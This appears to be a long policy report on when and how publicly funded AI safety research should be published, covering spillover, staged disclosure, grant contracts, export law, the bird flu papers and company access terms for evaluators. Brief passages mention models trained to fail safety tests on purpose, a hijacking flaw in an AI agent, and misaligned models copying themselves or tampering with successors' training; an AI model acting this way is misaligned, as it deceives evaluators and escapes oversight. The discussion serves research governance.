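*Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' scores on safety tests with their scores on general ability. Scores on about half of the safety tests, including those for alignment and truthfulness, largely tracked general ability. Scores for bias and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) were much less closely related to it. More capable models got worse safety scores on tests of whether a model could help with weapons.

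These correlations show that more capable models get better safety scores, not that safety research makes models more capable. Still, a programme that pays for higher scores on a test of truthfulness may end up paying for a more capable model.

Researchers can measure spillover directly by testing a model's abilities before and after applying a safety method. Tice and colleagues made this comparison and found that adding the documents about well-behaved AI lowered the models' average score on seven common ability tests by at most four percentage points. The models were small, so the result may not hold for the largest ones, but a public funder could ask every project that proposes a training method to run the same comparison.

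The argument for large spillovers is mostly theoretical. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) observes that nobody can make good use of an uncontrollable system for automated research, so alignment problems may be holding back progress, in which case solving them would speed it up. In *Expert Survey* (2025), which covered research priorities, one respondent feared that research on predicting new abilities would help people create dangerous ones and cancel out the safety benefit. This is only one person's opinion, but it is reasonable, because knowing what produces an ability helps people produce it.

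Making an AI system more obedient can make it more dangerous, even if its general ability stays the same. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment methods may raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that does exactly what its user wants will also do so for a malicious user. *Position* (2026) warns that governments could use alignment methods for censorship. Neither paper argues for stopping the research. *Misalignment or misuse?* recommends that each technical paper include a short assessment of how people might misuse its method, which would take very little effort.

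Nobody can yet weigh the harm from spillover against the benefit of publishing. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), no one has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The amount of effort that goes into safety research is also uncertain. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing went to safety, but *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that the figure relies on staff's best-effort labels for a single week. In the earlier example of the $30 million method, publication was worthwhile if spillover harmed the public by less than $7 million for each developer, but no funder can currently calculate that harm for a real method.

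### When disclosure favours defenders

The most useful framework for judging dual-use results came out of a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. GPT-2 could write plausible text, and OpenAI held back the largest version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University built and published a version of GPT-2 to show how easy it was to replicate.

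Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether arguments about software flaws apply to AI. They argued that a publication helps an attacker little if the attacker would have found the result anyway or lacks the skill to use it. It most helps attackers in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it.

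Who benefits from a publication depends on what is released. A scientific idea mainly helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help people who could not afford to train a model. A laboratory can therefore publish the idea and withhold the code, although others may soon write their own.

Publishing a problem helps defenders if they did not already know about it, if more people then work on it, if a good fix exists, and if that fix can be distributed cheaply. Software often meets the last two conditions, because a company can write a patch in weeks and send it to every user over the internet. By contrast, when a researcher published a weakness in master-key locks in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks in buildings around the world. Publishing nuclear research helps defenders even less, since the design of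 a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better shelter.

People who misuse AI often exploit human habits, which are also hard to change. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and people can't just stop recognising one another by voice. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but someone would have to monitor calls, and attackers could train their systems to avoid detection. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They considered only security, and accepted that the wider benefits of a publication could outweigh the harm.

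They also rejected the excuse that somebody else will publish soon. Every research group can say that about every other, so each should ask what rule it would want the whole field to follow.

Later writers extended the argument to whole models. Seger and colleagues pointed out that anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and train it to do new and dangerous things. For the most capable models, they recommended staged release or controlled access for researchers. Smith and colleagues stressed that the relevant risk is the risk openness adds, since people can also misuse widely available closed models. This correction is useful, but the added risk is larger when a company could have withdrawn the closed version.

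*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measured how vulnerable AI search engines are to manipulation. The research team published its overall findings because commercial services already sold such manipulation, so defenders would learn more from the figures than attackers would. It withheld the tools and templates that would have made manipulation easier.

Some weaknesses in AI models differ from those in master-key locks because a developer can repair a model on its own servers for every user at once, though it can't repair copies that people have downloaded.

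### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a public laboratory finds a weakness in the safeguards of several companies' models. Attackers do not know about it, but each month they have a 5% chance of finding it themselves. Once they know, they cause £20 million of harm a month. The companies need three months to repair the weakness after they hear about it. If nobody tells them, it lasts for 24 months, until new models replace the old ones.

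If the laboratory publishes immediately, attackers can use the weakness for the whole three months of repair, at a cost of £60 million.

With a staged release, the laboratory tells the companies in confidence and publishes once they have finished the repair. Attackers can do harm only if they find the weakness before then. The chance that they know about it is 5% in the first month, 9.75% in the second (1 − 0.95²) and about 14.3% in the third (1 − 0.95³). These add up to an average of 0.29 months of harm, or about £6 million.

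If the laboratory tells nobody, the chance that attackers know rises to 71% by the last month. Summing 1 − 0.95ᵗ over months *t* = 1 to 24 gives an average of 10.55 months of harm, or £211 million.

If nobody can repair the weakness, immediate publication lets attackers use it for all 24 months. A staged release gives them the last 21 months and a small chance of using it earlier. Secrecy does as much harm as it does when the weakness can be repaired.

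| What the laboratory does | Expected loss if companies can repair the weakness | Expected loss if nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes immediately | £60 million | £480 million |
| Tells companies, then publishes after three months | £6 million | £426 million |
| Tells nobody | £211 million | £211 million |

Secrecy is the worst policy if companies can repair the weakness and the best if they cannot. When they can repair it, staged release keeps its advantage even if there are some leaks. A one in ten chance that somebody at a company revealed the weakness on the first day would raise the expected loss only to about £11 million.

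The companies could also repair the weakness and never let the laboratory publish. That would do no more harm in the example, but other researchers could not check the repair or look for the same weakness elsewhere. A publication deadline also gives a slow company a reason to hurry.

The case for secrecy about an unrepairable weakness depends heavily on whether attackers would find it anyway. If their chance of finding it each month were 30% instead of 5%, secrecy would still cost £433 million, not much less than publication. Publishing would then be better if the warning helped people reduce the monthly harm by 10%, for example by not using the models for sensitive work. If the chance were 5%, the warning would have to reduce the harm by 56%.

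A laboratory can often warn people that a weakness exists without explaining how to exploit it. It should also tell the companies in confidence, even if they cannot fix their current models. Otherwise they may build the same weakness into their next models, and the loss will continue after the 24 months.

### Which results to withhold

The case for withholding research is weakest for policy studies. A comparison of testing laws gives an attacker nothing to use, and voters have a strong claim to read it. A government may have to remove confidential details about a company's security or the government's own negotiating position, but it can publish the rest.

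Theory is nearly as safe to publish. A proof about when testing works is little help to someone who wants to attack a model today, and other mathematicians need to check it. The exception is theory that shows how to train a much more capable system. A programme should screen out such work when it chooses projects.

Governments should usually publish verification methods too, since rivals have to trust the same tools. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* suggests developing them openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. But inspectors should keep the security layout of any particular data centre confidential.

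Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is harder to judge. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that people could use its tools to make models better at deception or to remove safeguards. *SAFER* (2025) presents a method for studying the systems that teach models which answers people prefer, and warns that malicious actors could use it to undermine safety training. But an attacker usually needs the model's weights to use such tools, and anyone with the weights can already remove safeguards by training the model further. Publishing general methods therefore adds little danger. Publishing a detailed map of the safeguards inside a widely used model could add more, so the model's developer should see the map before publication.

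Secrecy is easiest to justify for the contents of dangerous-capability tests, since questions about biological or chemical weapons can help an attacker. But complete secrecy would leave a young field without shared methods. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) found few studies of how much AI adds to a person's ability to cause harm, and called for methods that others can repeat. A laboratory can publish how it recruited participants and calculated the result without releasing the questions.

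| Type of result | Case for withholding | What to publish | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy studies | Very weak | Nearly everything | Confidential company or government details |
| Theory | Weak | Proofs and assumptions | Rarely, a method for much more capable systems |
| Verification methods | Weak | Designs, code and known limits | Security details of particular sites, and flaws until someone repairs them |
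| Interpretability | Moderate for some results | General methods and findings | Detailed maps of safeguards in widely used models |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Strong for their contents | Methods, effort and headline results | Questions and answers about weapons, and tests still in use |

Navaie describes four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with parts removed, access for approved outsiders, and delayed release. Under Navaie's proposal, a committee with at least one member from outside the project would decide on each restriction. It would have to write down who could misuse the result and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether a milder restriction would be enough. It would also set a date or condition for reviewing the restriction. The public would know that material had been withheld and who had decided this, and anyone could challenge a restriction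 still in place after its review date.

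## The rules that decide what is published

Suppose a British university team with an Alignment Project grant works out how to train an AI model to fail safety tests on purpose. Testers need the finding because it would show them what to look for, but a developer could also use it to hide that a model is dangerous. One member of the team is a doctoral student from India, and another works at an American university. Before publishing the paper, the team has to satisfy the grant contract, the funder's wishes, and the export and secrecy laws of two countries.

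### The grant agreement

Under DSIT's *The Alignment Project Grant Funding Agreement*, the university owns everything the team produces. In return, DSIT gets a free, worldwide and irrevocable licence to use the material in support of other projects. The licence covers publication, so DSIT could probably release the finding even if the university wanted to save it for a start-up, though DSIT is not obliged to.

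On the most natural reading of the agreement, the team can publish its results without asking permission. The definition of confidential information is broad enough to cover nearly every result, because it includes information "developed by the Parties in the course of delivering the Funded Activities". But paragraph 12 only stops the team from disclosing confidential information "belonging to the Authority", meaning DSIT, and the team's results belong to the university.

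The rules are less clear when AISI has helped. Teams typically talk to their AISI sponsors every month. If the sponsor lends the team an unpublished test, it still belongs to DSIT. Information "derived from" confidential information is also confidential, so the team would need written consent to publish a paper that revealed the questions. The agreement does not cover who owns an idea that came up during a call.

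The confidentiality terms favour the government. DSIT can share the team's confidential information with other departments and with its contractors without giving the researchers a say, as long as it shares only what the recipients need and they promise to protect it. This would help if weapons experts had to see a result quickly.

The agreement for AISI's largest grant programme also does not require anyone to publish. A research grant can pay for publication, and AISI judged proposals partly on how the findings would be "disseminated, shared with key stakeholders, and/or applied in practice", but a confidential briefing for one company could meet that test. AISI's first grant scheme, which was smaller, had stricter rules. According to the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, winners had to make "every reasonable effort" to get their findings to the public and had to release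 any software as open source, unless the funder agreed otherwise in writing.

### Permission to publish

The Alignment Project agreement defines "Publication" as any announcement, comment or publication of publicity material about the project or DSIT, but none of its paragraphs uses the term. The definition probably comes from the government's template for all grants. The current version, the UK government's *Model Grant Funding Agreement* (2025), has almost the same definition and an optional clause that uses it.

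Under that clause, a recipient may not make a Publication without the department's written agreement. It must send the exact wording at least ten working days in advance, and the department has five working days to approve it, ask for changes or refuse. If the department refuses, it must give written reasons, and the recipient can dispute the refusal. The clause appears under the heading "Publicity", so it was probably written for press releases, but a scientific paper could count as an "announcement" about the funded work.

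DSIT left this clause out of the Alignment Project agreement. The unused definition is probably careless drafting rather than a hidden restriction, since the published version still has a margin note in which an official asks whether another clause needs changing.

AISI's own guidance is more cautious than the contract and does not promise applicants that they can publish freely. Asked whether researchers would need approval to publish, AISI replied that any restrictions would be decided "on a case-by-case basis", depending on the funder and the type of project. It advised researchers who expected to publish to check with their sponsors and clarify any requirements with the funder before releasing results. Projects with venture capital might face extra limits to protect commercial information.

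In some ways this informal check protects researchers less than the template's stricter clause. The sponsor has no deadline for replying and does not have to give reasons, and the team has no specific way to challenge the answer. The team also has good reason to keep DSIT happy, because DSIT can end the grant at short notice and can demand its money back if an employee of the university "brings the Authority into disrepute". A junior researcher might hesitate to publish a paper that embarrassed AISI, even if nobody had told them not to.

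The early signs are good, though. One of the first papers from the programme, which showed how a few altered training examples could undo a safety method, came out within months. DSIT could turn this practice into a right by adding one sentence to the agreement that allows recipients to publish their results unless DSIT objects in writing by a fixed date.

### Fundamental research and classification

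An American university with a federal grant can rely on a clearer rule. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, US officials worried that the Soviet Union was using American science to improve its weapons, and considered controls on unclassified research. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the question. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired the panel, which reported in 1982. It found that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to the loss.

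The Corson panel accepted that a few unclassified subjects might need some protection. A subject had to meet all of these conditions:

- The technology was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and its application.
- It had direct military uses, or it was dual-use and involved production techniques.
- The Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit soon.
- The United States was the only source of the information, or the other sources were friendly countries that protected it equally well.

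For these subjects, researchers would send a paper to the government when they submit it to the journal. Officials would have 60 days to ask for changes, but the university would keep the right to publish.

AI easily meets the first condition, and some safety findings meet the second and third. Few would meet the fourth, because Chinese laboratories run many of the same tests and publish some of their results. By the Corson panel's standards, most AI safety research would therefore remain open.

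President Reagan's administration chose a simpler rule in September 1985. *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), also known as National Security Decision Directive 189 or NSDD-189, covers fundamental research, the basic and applied work that scientists ordinarily publish. The products of this research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded research, the government must classify it, which means formally deciding that the information is secret. Agencies must consider classification before they award a grant and review their grants periodically afterwards. They may not restrict unclassified fundamental research unless a law provides for it.

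Under this rule, an official who wants to stop a paper has to either classify the work, with all the procedure that involves, or let the researchers publish. Without the rule, an official could easily ask a professor in private to leave something out.

Scientists mostly welcomed the directive. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an article in *Physics Today*, called it a milestone in a debate that began in 1976. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive and its accompanying memorandum contained a loophole. The exception for laws is large because it includes export controls.

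NSDD-189 is still in force. The Defense Department reaffirmed it in guidance released in August 2025, according to COGR (2025), an association of American research universities. The guidance advises officials not to impose publication reviews on fundamental research unless a law or regulation requires them. It presumes that all basic research the department funds is fundamental, as is applied research on university campuses. COGR warned that new rules on "controlled unclassified information", which holders must protect even though it is not secret, could make it harder to tell which research is fundamental.

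The directive has two limits that matter for AI. It is a presidential policy, so a later president can withdraw it without asking Congress. It also does not require anyone to publish. It mainly protects researchers who want to publish from officials who want to stop them, so US CAISI, where the officials themselves hold the results, could stop releasing reports without classifying anything.

The UK has no close equivalent. For the British members of the team, the contract matters more than any general policy.

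### Export controls

Export controls apply to information as well as goods. Under American rules, explaining a controlled technology to a foreign student counts as an export. Published information is exempt, and so are the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so.

Because of that condition, a publication clause can also restrict who may take part in the research. If a sponsor can veto the paper, the research may no longer qualify for the exemption. The university might then need a licence before a foreign student could work on any part of the project that involved controlled technology.

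Most AI safety research does not involve anything on the control lists. The United States came closest to controlling AI models themselves in January 2025, when the Commerce Department added the weights of the most powerful closed models to its list. The rule covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and exempted any model whose weights were already public. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

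British law also exempts information in the public domain, but its exemption for unpublished research is narrower than the American one. It covers "basic scientific research", which excludes work aimed mainly at a practical goal, whereas the American definition includes applied research. Nearly all AI safety research has a practical goal. If the team's project involved a listed technology, the team might therefore need a licence to send a draft to its American member. Even unlisted technology needs a licence if the sender knows that the recipient wants it for weapons of mass destruction. The Alignment Project agreement makes the university responsible for obeying these laws in every country where it operates.

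Export law works best when officials can describe what they want to control, such as a type of rocket engine. It is badly suited to a method that makes a model fail tests, because the method may be a few paragraphs of text and a government is unlikely to list it before somebody invents it.

### Checks on foreign partners

Governments also check the people and organisations involved in research. An Indian student would need a certificate from the Foreign Office before starting a doctorate in AI in Britain. The certificate scheme covers sensitive subjects and exempts citizens of some allied countries. British universities can ask a government advice team about the risks of a foreign partnership. In AISI's first grant scheme, up to 30% of a grant's cost could go to partners abroad, and the British organisation had to check those partners itself.

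The government can also stop a university from licensing its technology. In 2022 it blocked the University of Manchester from licensing a design for a vision sensor to a Chinese company. Scientists at the university had already published papers about the sensor, so the decision affected the commercial rights more than the underlying science.

The American checks are becoming stricter. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), released in August, calls for automated vetting of research proposals and continuous monitoring of some funded projects. It would also ban fundamental research funding for companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. On the day the strategy came out, the Pentagon told 30 universities to review their foreign ties, according to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*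 (2026).

The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, gave the universities until 31 August 2026 to audit their foreign collaborations, look for exposure of sensitive or export-controlled research and end any problematic partnerships. It made this a condition of future research funding. The department also reviews the security risks of fundamental research proposals before it funds them. Its *Component Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026) guides officials in deciding what precautions to require.

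Congress has considered going further with the SAFE Research Act, which would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had recently worked with certain institutions in China and other rival countries. Universities lobbied against it, and Congress left it out of the defence act that President Trump signed in December 2025, according to *Washington Update* (2026), a newsletter from APLU, an association of public universities.

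These checks influence who can write an unclassified paper, though none of them prevents a researcher from publishing one. An American professor could probably compare deception tests with a laboratory in Shanghai legally, but the university's lawyers might advise against it because an audit could put all of the university's defence grants at risk. Such advice would discourage the cooperation between rivals that safety research needs most.

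The strategy has mixed aims. The White House wants American research to stay open, hopes to attract foreign talent, and asks agencies to reduce unnecessary classification. It also wants federally funded researchers to spend more time with national security officials, including at classified levels. That could direct safety researchers to important problems, but researchers who have seen secret information have to be more careful about what they publish.

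### The bird flu papers

The best-known attempt to withhold publicly funded results began in 2011, after the researchers had finished the work. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin sent one to *Nature*.

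In December 2011 a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The US government relayed the request but did not try to enforce it. The work was unclassified, and some of it had taken place in the Netherlands. Fouchier had also described the main result at a conference in Malta that September, so other virologists already knew the result was possible.

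The journals were willing to wait while the government looked for a way to give the full details to scientists who needed them, such as those watching for dangerous mutations in wild birds. But nobody had such a system ready. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization concluded that creating one would take too long and recommended publishing both papers in full after a delay. The advisory board read revised versions in March and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

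The Dutch government had told Fouchier that sending the manuscript to an American journal was an export that required a licence. Fouchier applied under protest and received one in April. In 2013 a Dutch court sided with the government, finding that the research had a practical aim and so did not count as basic scientific research. An appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, which left the question open. The British exemption comes from the same European law, so a British court might face the same argument over AI safety research.

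The full details were published after six months of argument. A better outcome would have required a decision about the risk before the experiments began and an existing way to share the details with the people who needed them. Safety researchers who find a weakness in an AI model are better placed to share details this way, because they usually know which companies can repair it.

The American government moved its reviews to an earlier stage. In March 2012 it told agencies to check the projects they funded for seven types of experiment on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. It stopped funding some of the riskiest flu and coronavirus research in 2014, and from 2017 it allowed such projects again after individual review. A broader policy in May 2024 also encouraged, but did not require, universities to oversee computer models that could help somebody design a dangerous pathogen.

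In May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order ending federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research in China and other countries with inadequate oversight. Such research makes pathogens more harmful or more contagious. The order suspended funding for it elsewhere until the White House science office produced a new policy. The office missed its 120-day deadline. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years.

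The biology rules depend on lists of pathogens and experiments. Scientists can check these lists before applying for a grant, although the lists can miss new dangers. AI safety has no comparable list, but a funder could start its own short list, with entries such as methods for hiding a model's abilities, methods for removing safeguards, and test questions about weapons.

### How government institutes disclose their own results

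A government laboratory does not have to negotiate with a grant recipient, so it has more freedom to publish or withhold its work. AISI usually publishes its general methods and overall scores but withholds the questions in its most sensitive tests. It has also released Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, so that others can build their own tests.

AISI has sometimes withheld the names of the models it tested. In May 2024 it published results for five models from major companies and called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Readers could learn what AI could do in general, but a hospital choosing between two of the models could not tell which was safer. Later that year AISI and its American counterpart named the Anthropic and OpenAI models in their joint test reports.

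The two institutes have also used staged release. In July 2025 US CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can use a computer for its owner. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the computer the system was using, and the attack worked about half the time. US CAISI told OpenAI, which repaired the flaws within one working day and described the episode publicly that September. AISI reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and the public account gave far less detail about those.

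This was a good result for the public, since attackers had almost no time to exploit the flaws, which were eventually made public. But most of the published account came from OpenAI. If a company does not want to discuss a flaw, outsiders depend on the institute to report it, and the American centre has stopped publishing. Its best-known earlier report was about DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download, so the centre did not need a company's permission to test them.

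British citizens can use the Freedom of Information Act to ask DSIT for AISI's records. DSIT first decides whether an exemption applies, such as for national security or commercial interests, and the applicant can appeal to an independent commissioner. The act does not cover ARIA. Applicants also need to know what to ask for, which is difficult because neither AISI nor US CAISI publishes a list of the studies it has withheld.

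### Ways to design the review

Before paying for a project, a funder can decide whether it is sensitive, as NSDD-189 requires. The researchers then know the terms before they hire foreign students or promise a paper to a journal, and a university that objects can turn the money down. The Alignment Project could make this decision during the four weeks in which applicants already work on their proposals with an AISI sponsor.

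The weakness of deciding early what can be published is that nobody knows in advance what research will find. A team studying why models sometimes underperform on tests might discover only halfway through how to make them underperform on command. Officials who fear missing something may mark whole subjects as sensitive, and the most talented researchers may then go elsewhere. An early decision therefore works best for projects that are plainly dangerous from the start, such as writing test questions about nerve agents.

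A time-limited delay deals better with surprises. The Corson panel suggested 60 days, and Google's security researchers usually give companies 90 days to repair a software flaw before publishing the details. The British template allows only ten working days, which is enough to read a paper but rarely enough to repair a model. It also has no rule for when the department fails to reply, and since the recipient needs written agreement, no reply has the same effect as a refusal. It would be safer to let researchers publish when the deadline passes, because officials would then have to act to stop a paper.

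Delaying publication does not help if nobody can repair the weakness, and officials may keep renewing the delay. A contract could allow one extension, with written reasons, and then require the government either to classify the work or to let the researchers publish it. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* mentions plans for further academic grant programmes, so DSIT could include such a clause in the next agreement.

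An independent review board would take the decision from the author, who wants to publish, and the official, who will be blamed if something goes wrong. The board that considered the bird flu papers had expertise and was willing to change its mind publicly when it got new information. However, it could only advise, and it saw the papers too late. A later American panel for reviewing risky virus experiments did not reveal its members' names, so outsiders could not judge whether they were independent. Conflicts of interest would also be hard to avoid, as they are in awarding grants.

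Even good reviewers would make many mistakes, because dangerous papers are rare. Suppose a programme produces 180 papers, four of which are dangerous. The board catches three of the four but also stops 10% of the 176 harmless ones, or about 18. It would hold back about 21 papers, and six in seven of them would be harmless. A quick first check could reduce the board's workload by sending it only doubtful papers, but the board would still need the appeals and review dates that Navaie proposed.

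A public register could list all the work that a government had withheld, with the funder, the general type of harm, who made the decision and the date of the next review. Parliament and the press could then see whether restrictions were rare or routine. The United States has something like this for patents. The government can order an inventor to keep an invention secret, and each year it publishes the number of orders in force, which is several thousand, but not what the inventions are. In his order on gain-of-function research, Trump also asked for public information about the projects it covered, including, where the law allowed, those that the government had stopped.

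An entry in such a register can reveal sensitive information. If it recorded that a team had found a way round a particular model's safeguards, attackers would know that a way existed and might look for it. The register could instead use broad categories and add an entry only after the companies had fixed the problem. Officials could still leave out a result that was merely embarrassing, and nobody outside would know.

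Registering every project when it starts would make such omissions easier to notice. Medical researchers do this with clinical trials, partly so that a company cannot hide a trial with bad results. If a funder listed each AI safety project with its question and expected end date, anyone could see which projects had finished without publishing, and ask why.

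## Dependence on companies and on politics

A register of projects would show a study that ended without a paper, but not one that nobody funded or that researchers abandoned because a company would not let them examine a model. A programme can become less open or less independent in these ways without any official deciding to keep a result secret.

### What the companies give

OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project is the easiest to assess, because it went into a fund that AISI runs. At the average grant of £450,000, OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects. The company cannot have had much influence on the first research agenda, because ministers presented it as a new backer only in February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, five months after applications closed. OpenAI's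 vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, said then that the field needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

The risk is greater in later rounds. Officials who hope to keep a fifth of their budget have a reason to avoid topics that would annoy OpenAI, even if nobody at the company asks them to. There is no sign of this yet, and one of the first projects exposed a weakness in a training method that companies might rely on.

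Some of the programme's seven advisers also have ties to AI companies. The UK government disclosed that Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. For Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, it listed only his post at Carnegie Mellon University. Experts without such ties are scarce, so excluding everyone who has them would be a mistake, but listing every tie would have no downside.

The UK's new biosecurity laboratory will depend much more heavily on companies. The government is putting in £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million, so the two companies could provide two-thirds of the laboratory's resources. None of their share is cash, according to *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its models through its biodefence programme. Anthropic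 will give up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The announcement did not name a director, a site or a start date.

A model credit probably costs the company that issues it less than its face value, and the laboratory can spend it only with that company. Suppose a scientist wants to know which AI model is best at spotting a new virus in hospital data. Testing the donors' models is free, but testing a rival's model or an open-weight one uses cash that could have paid a colleague. The scientist may sensibly stick to the donors' models, which are among the most capable, but over several years the laboratory will learn much more about those two companies' products than about anyone else's. It would also find it awkward to report that one of those products had helped somebody design a pathogen.

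NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, has promised British safety researchers $250 million in computing over five years. That averages $50 million a year, more than two-fifths of AISI's average annual budget. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) lists the recipients as Imperial College and two research groups, one led by Oxford University and the other by University College London. They will study the safety of AI agents, the security of open models and defences against real-world threats. British cloud companies are supposed to supply the computing, but in October NVIDIA had not settled which ones or on what terms. NVIDIA also plans to invest in five British start-ups.

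The three topics are worth studying, but they leave out how governments could track or limit the use of NVIDIA's chips, a topic the company might like less. Gifts of computing also favour some methods over others. They are more useful to an experimenter who trains hundreds of models than to a lawyer comparing two countries' testing rules, who needs a salary and a library. If company support comes mainly as credits and chips, then without anyone having chosen it, safety research will grow much faster than governance research.

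Supporters of company involvement reply that outsiders could not study the most advanced systems without it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this case. Until recently, outside testers usually saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Some of the worst dangers may appear earlier, while the company is using the model internally. For example, a misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor's training. The risk also depends on whether the company's monitoring covers all its systems, which outsiders cannot learn by questioning a finished model. Apollo Research cites an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as a failure that tests of a finished model could not have caught. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*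 (2026) attributes that attack to OpenAI's autonomous systems.

The reply is convincing about access but not about funding. A researcher who wants to see how a company monitors its models needs the company's permission, but the company can give it without choosing the topic or paying for the work.

### How access terms limit publication

From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI models, study internal data and interview staff for about 11 weeks to investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026).

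The terms of the assessment allowed Anthropic to redact any information that was not already public. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could speed up other developers.

The remaining evidence allows very different conclusions. METR's main public calculation uses a composite of many test scores, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The result depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks varies. Other assumptions give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of them fit the data about equally well, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. At the low end, hardly anything has changed, while at the high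 end progress has nearly tripled. METR's team settled on about two partly because of evidence that nobody outside can see. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow progress down, writes Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions. Publishing details of how a company speeds up its research is a clear case of capability spillover, and a public laboratory might withhold them too. But Anthropic decided which details to withhold on those grounds, and it also had a commercial interest in protecting them. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

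Even so, METR was able to publish conclusions that did not suit Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast. In a private version of the same report, it called it "plausible" that AI was more than doubling the speed. METR read both versions and said that the public one understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. METR could publish this because the terms let it state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and explain whether its findings depended on that evidence.

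The terms on which companies give evaluators access change from one assessment to the next. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, then approved which non-public facts it could disclose. In the autumn assessment, METR neither asked for nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have worked in Anthropic's offices with its internal tools since October, under an arrangement that lets the company require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it shows more to evaluators, who then publish evidence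 and "reasoned conclusions". Readers have to trust the evaluators' judgement about whatever remains unpublished.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September 2026. Two months later OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as "embedded assessors", outside organisations whose staff work inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Critics told NPR that the terms fell well short of the promise. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, and Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with employees OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

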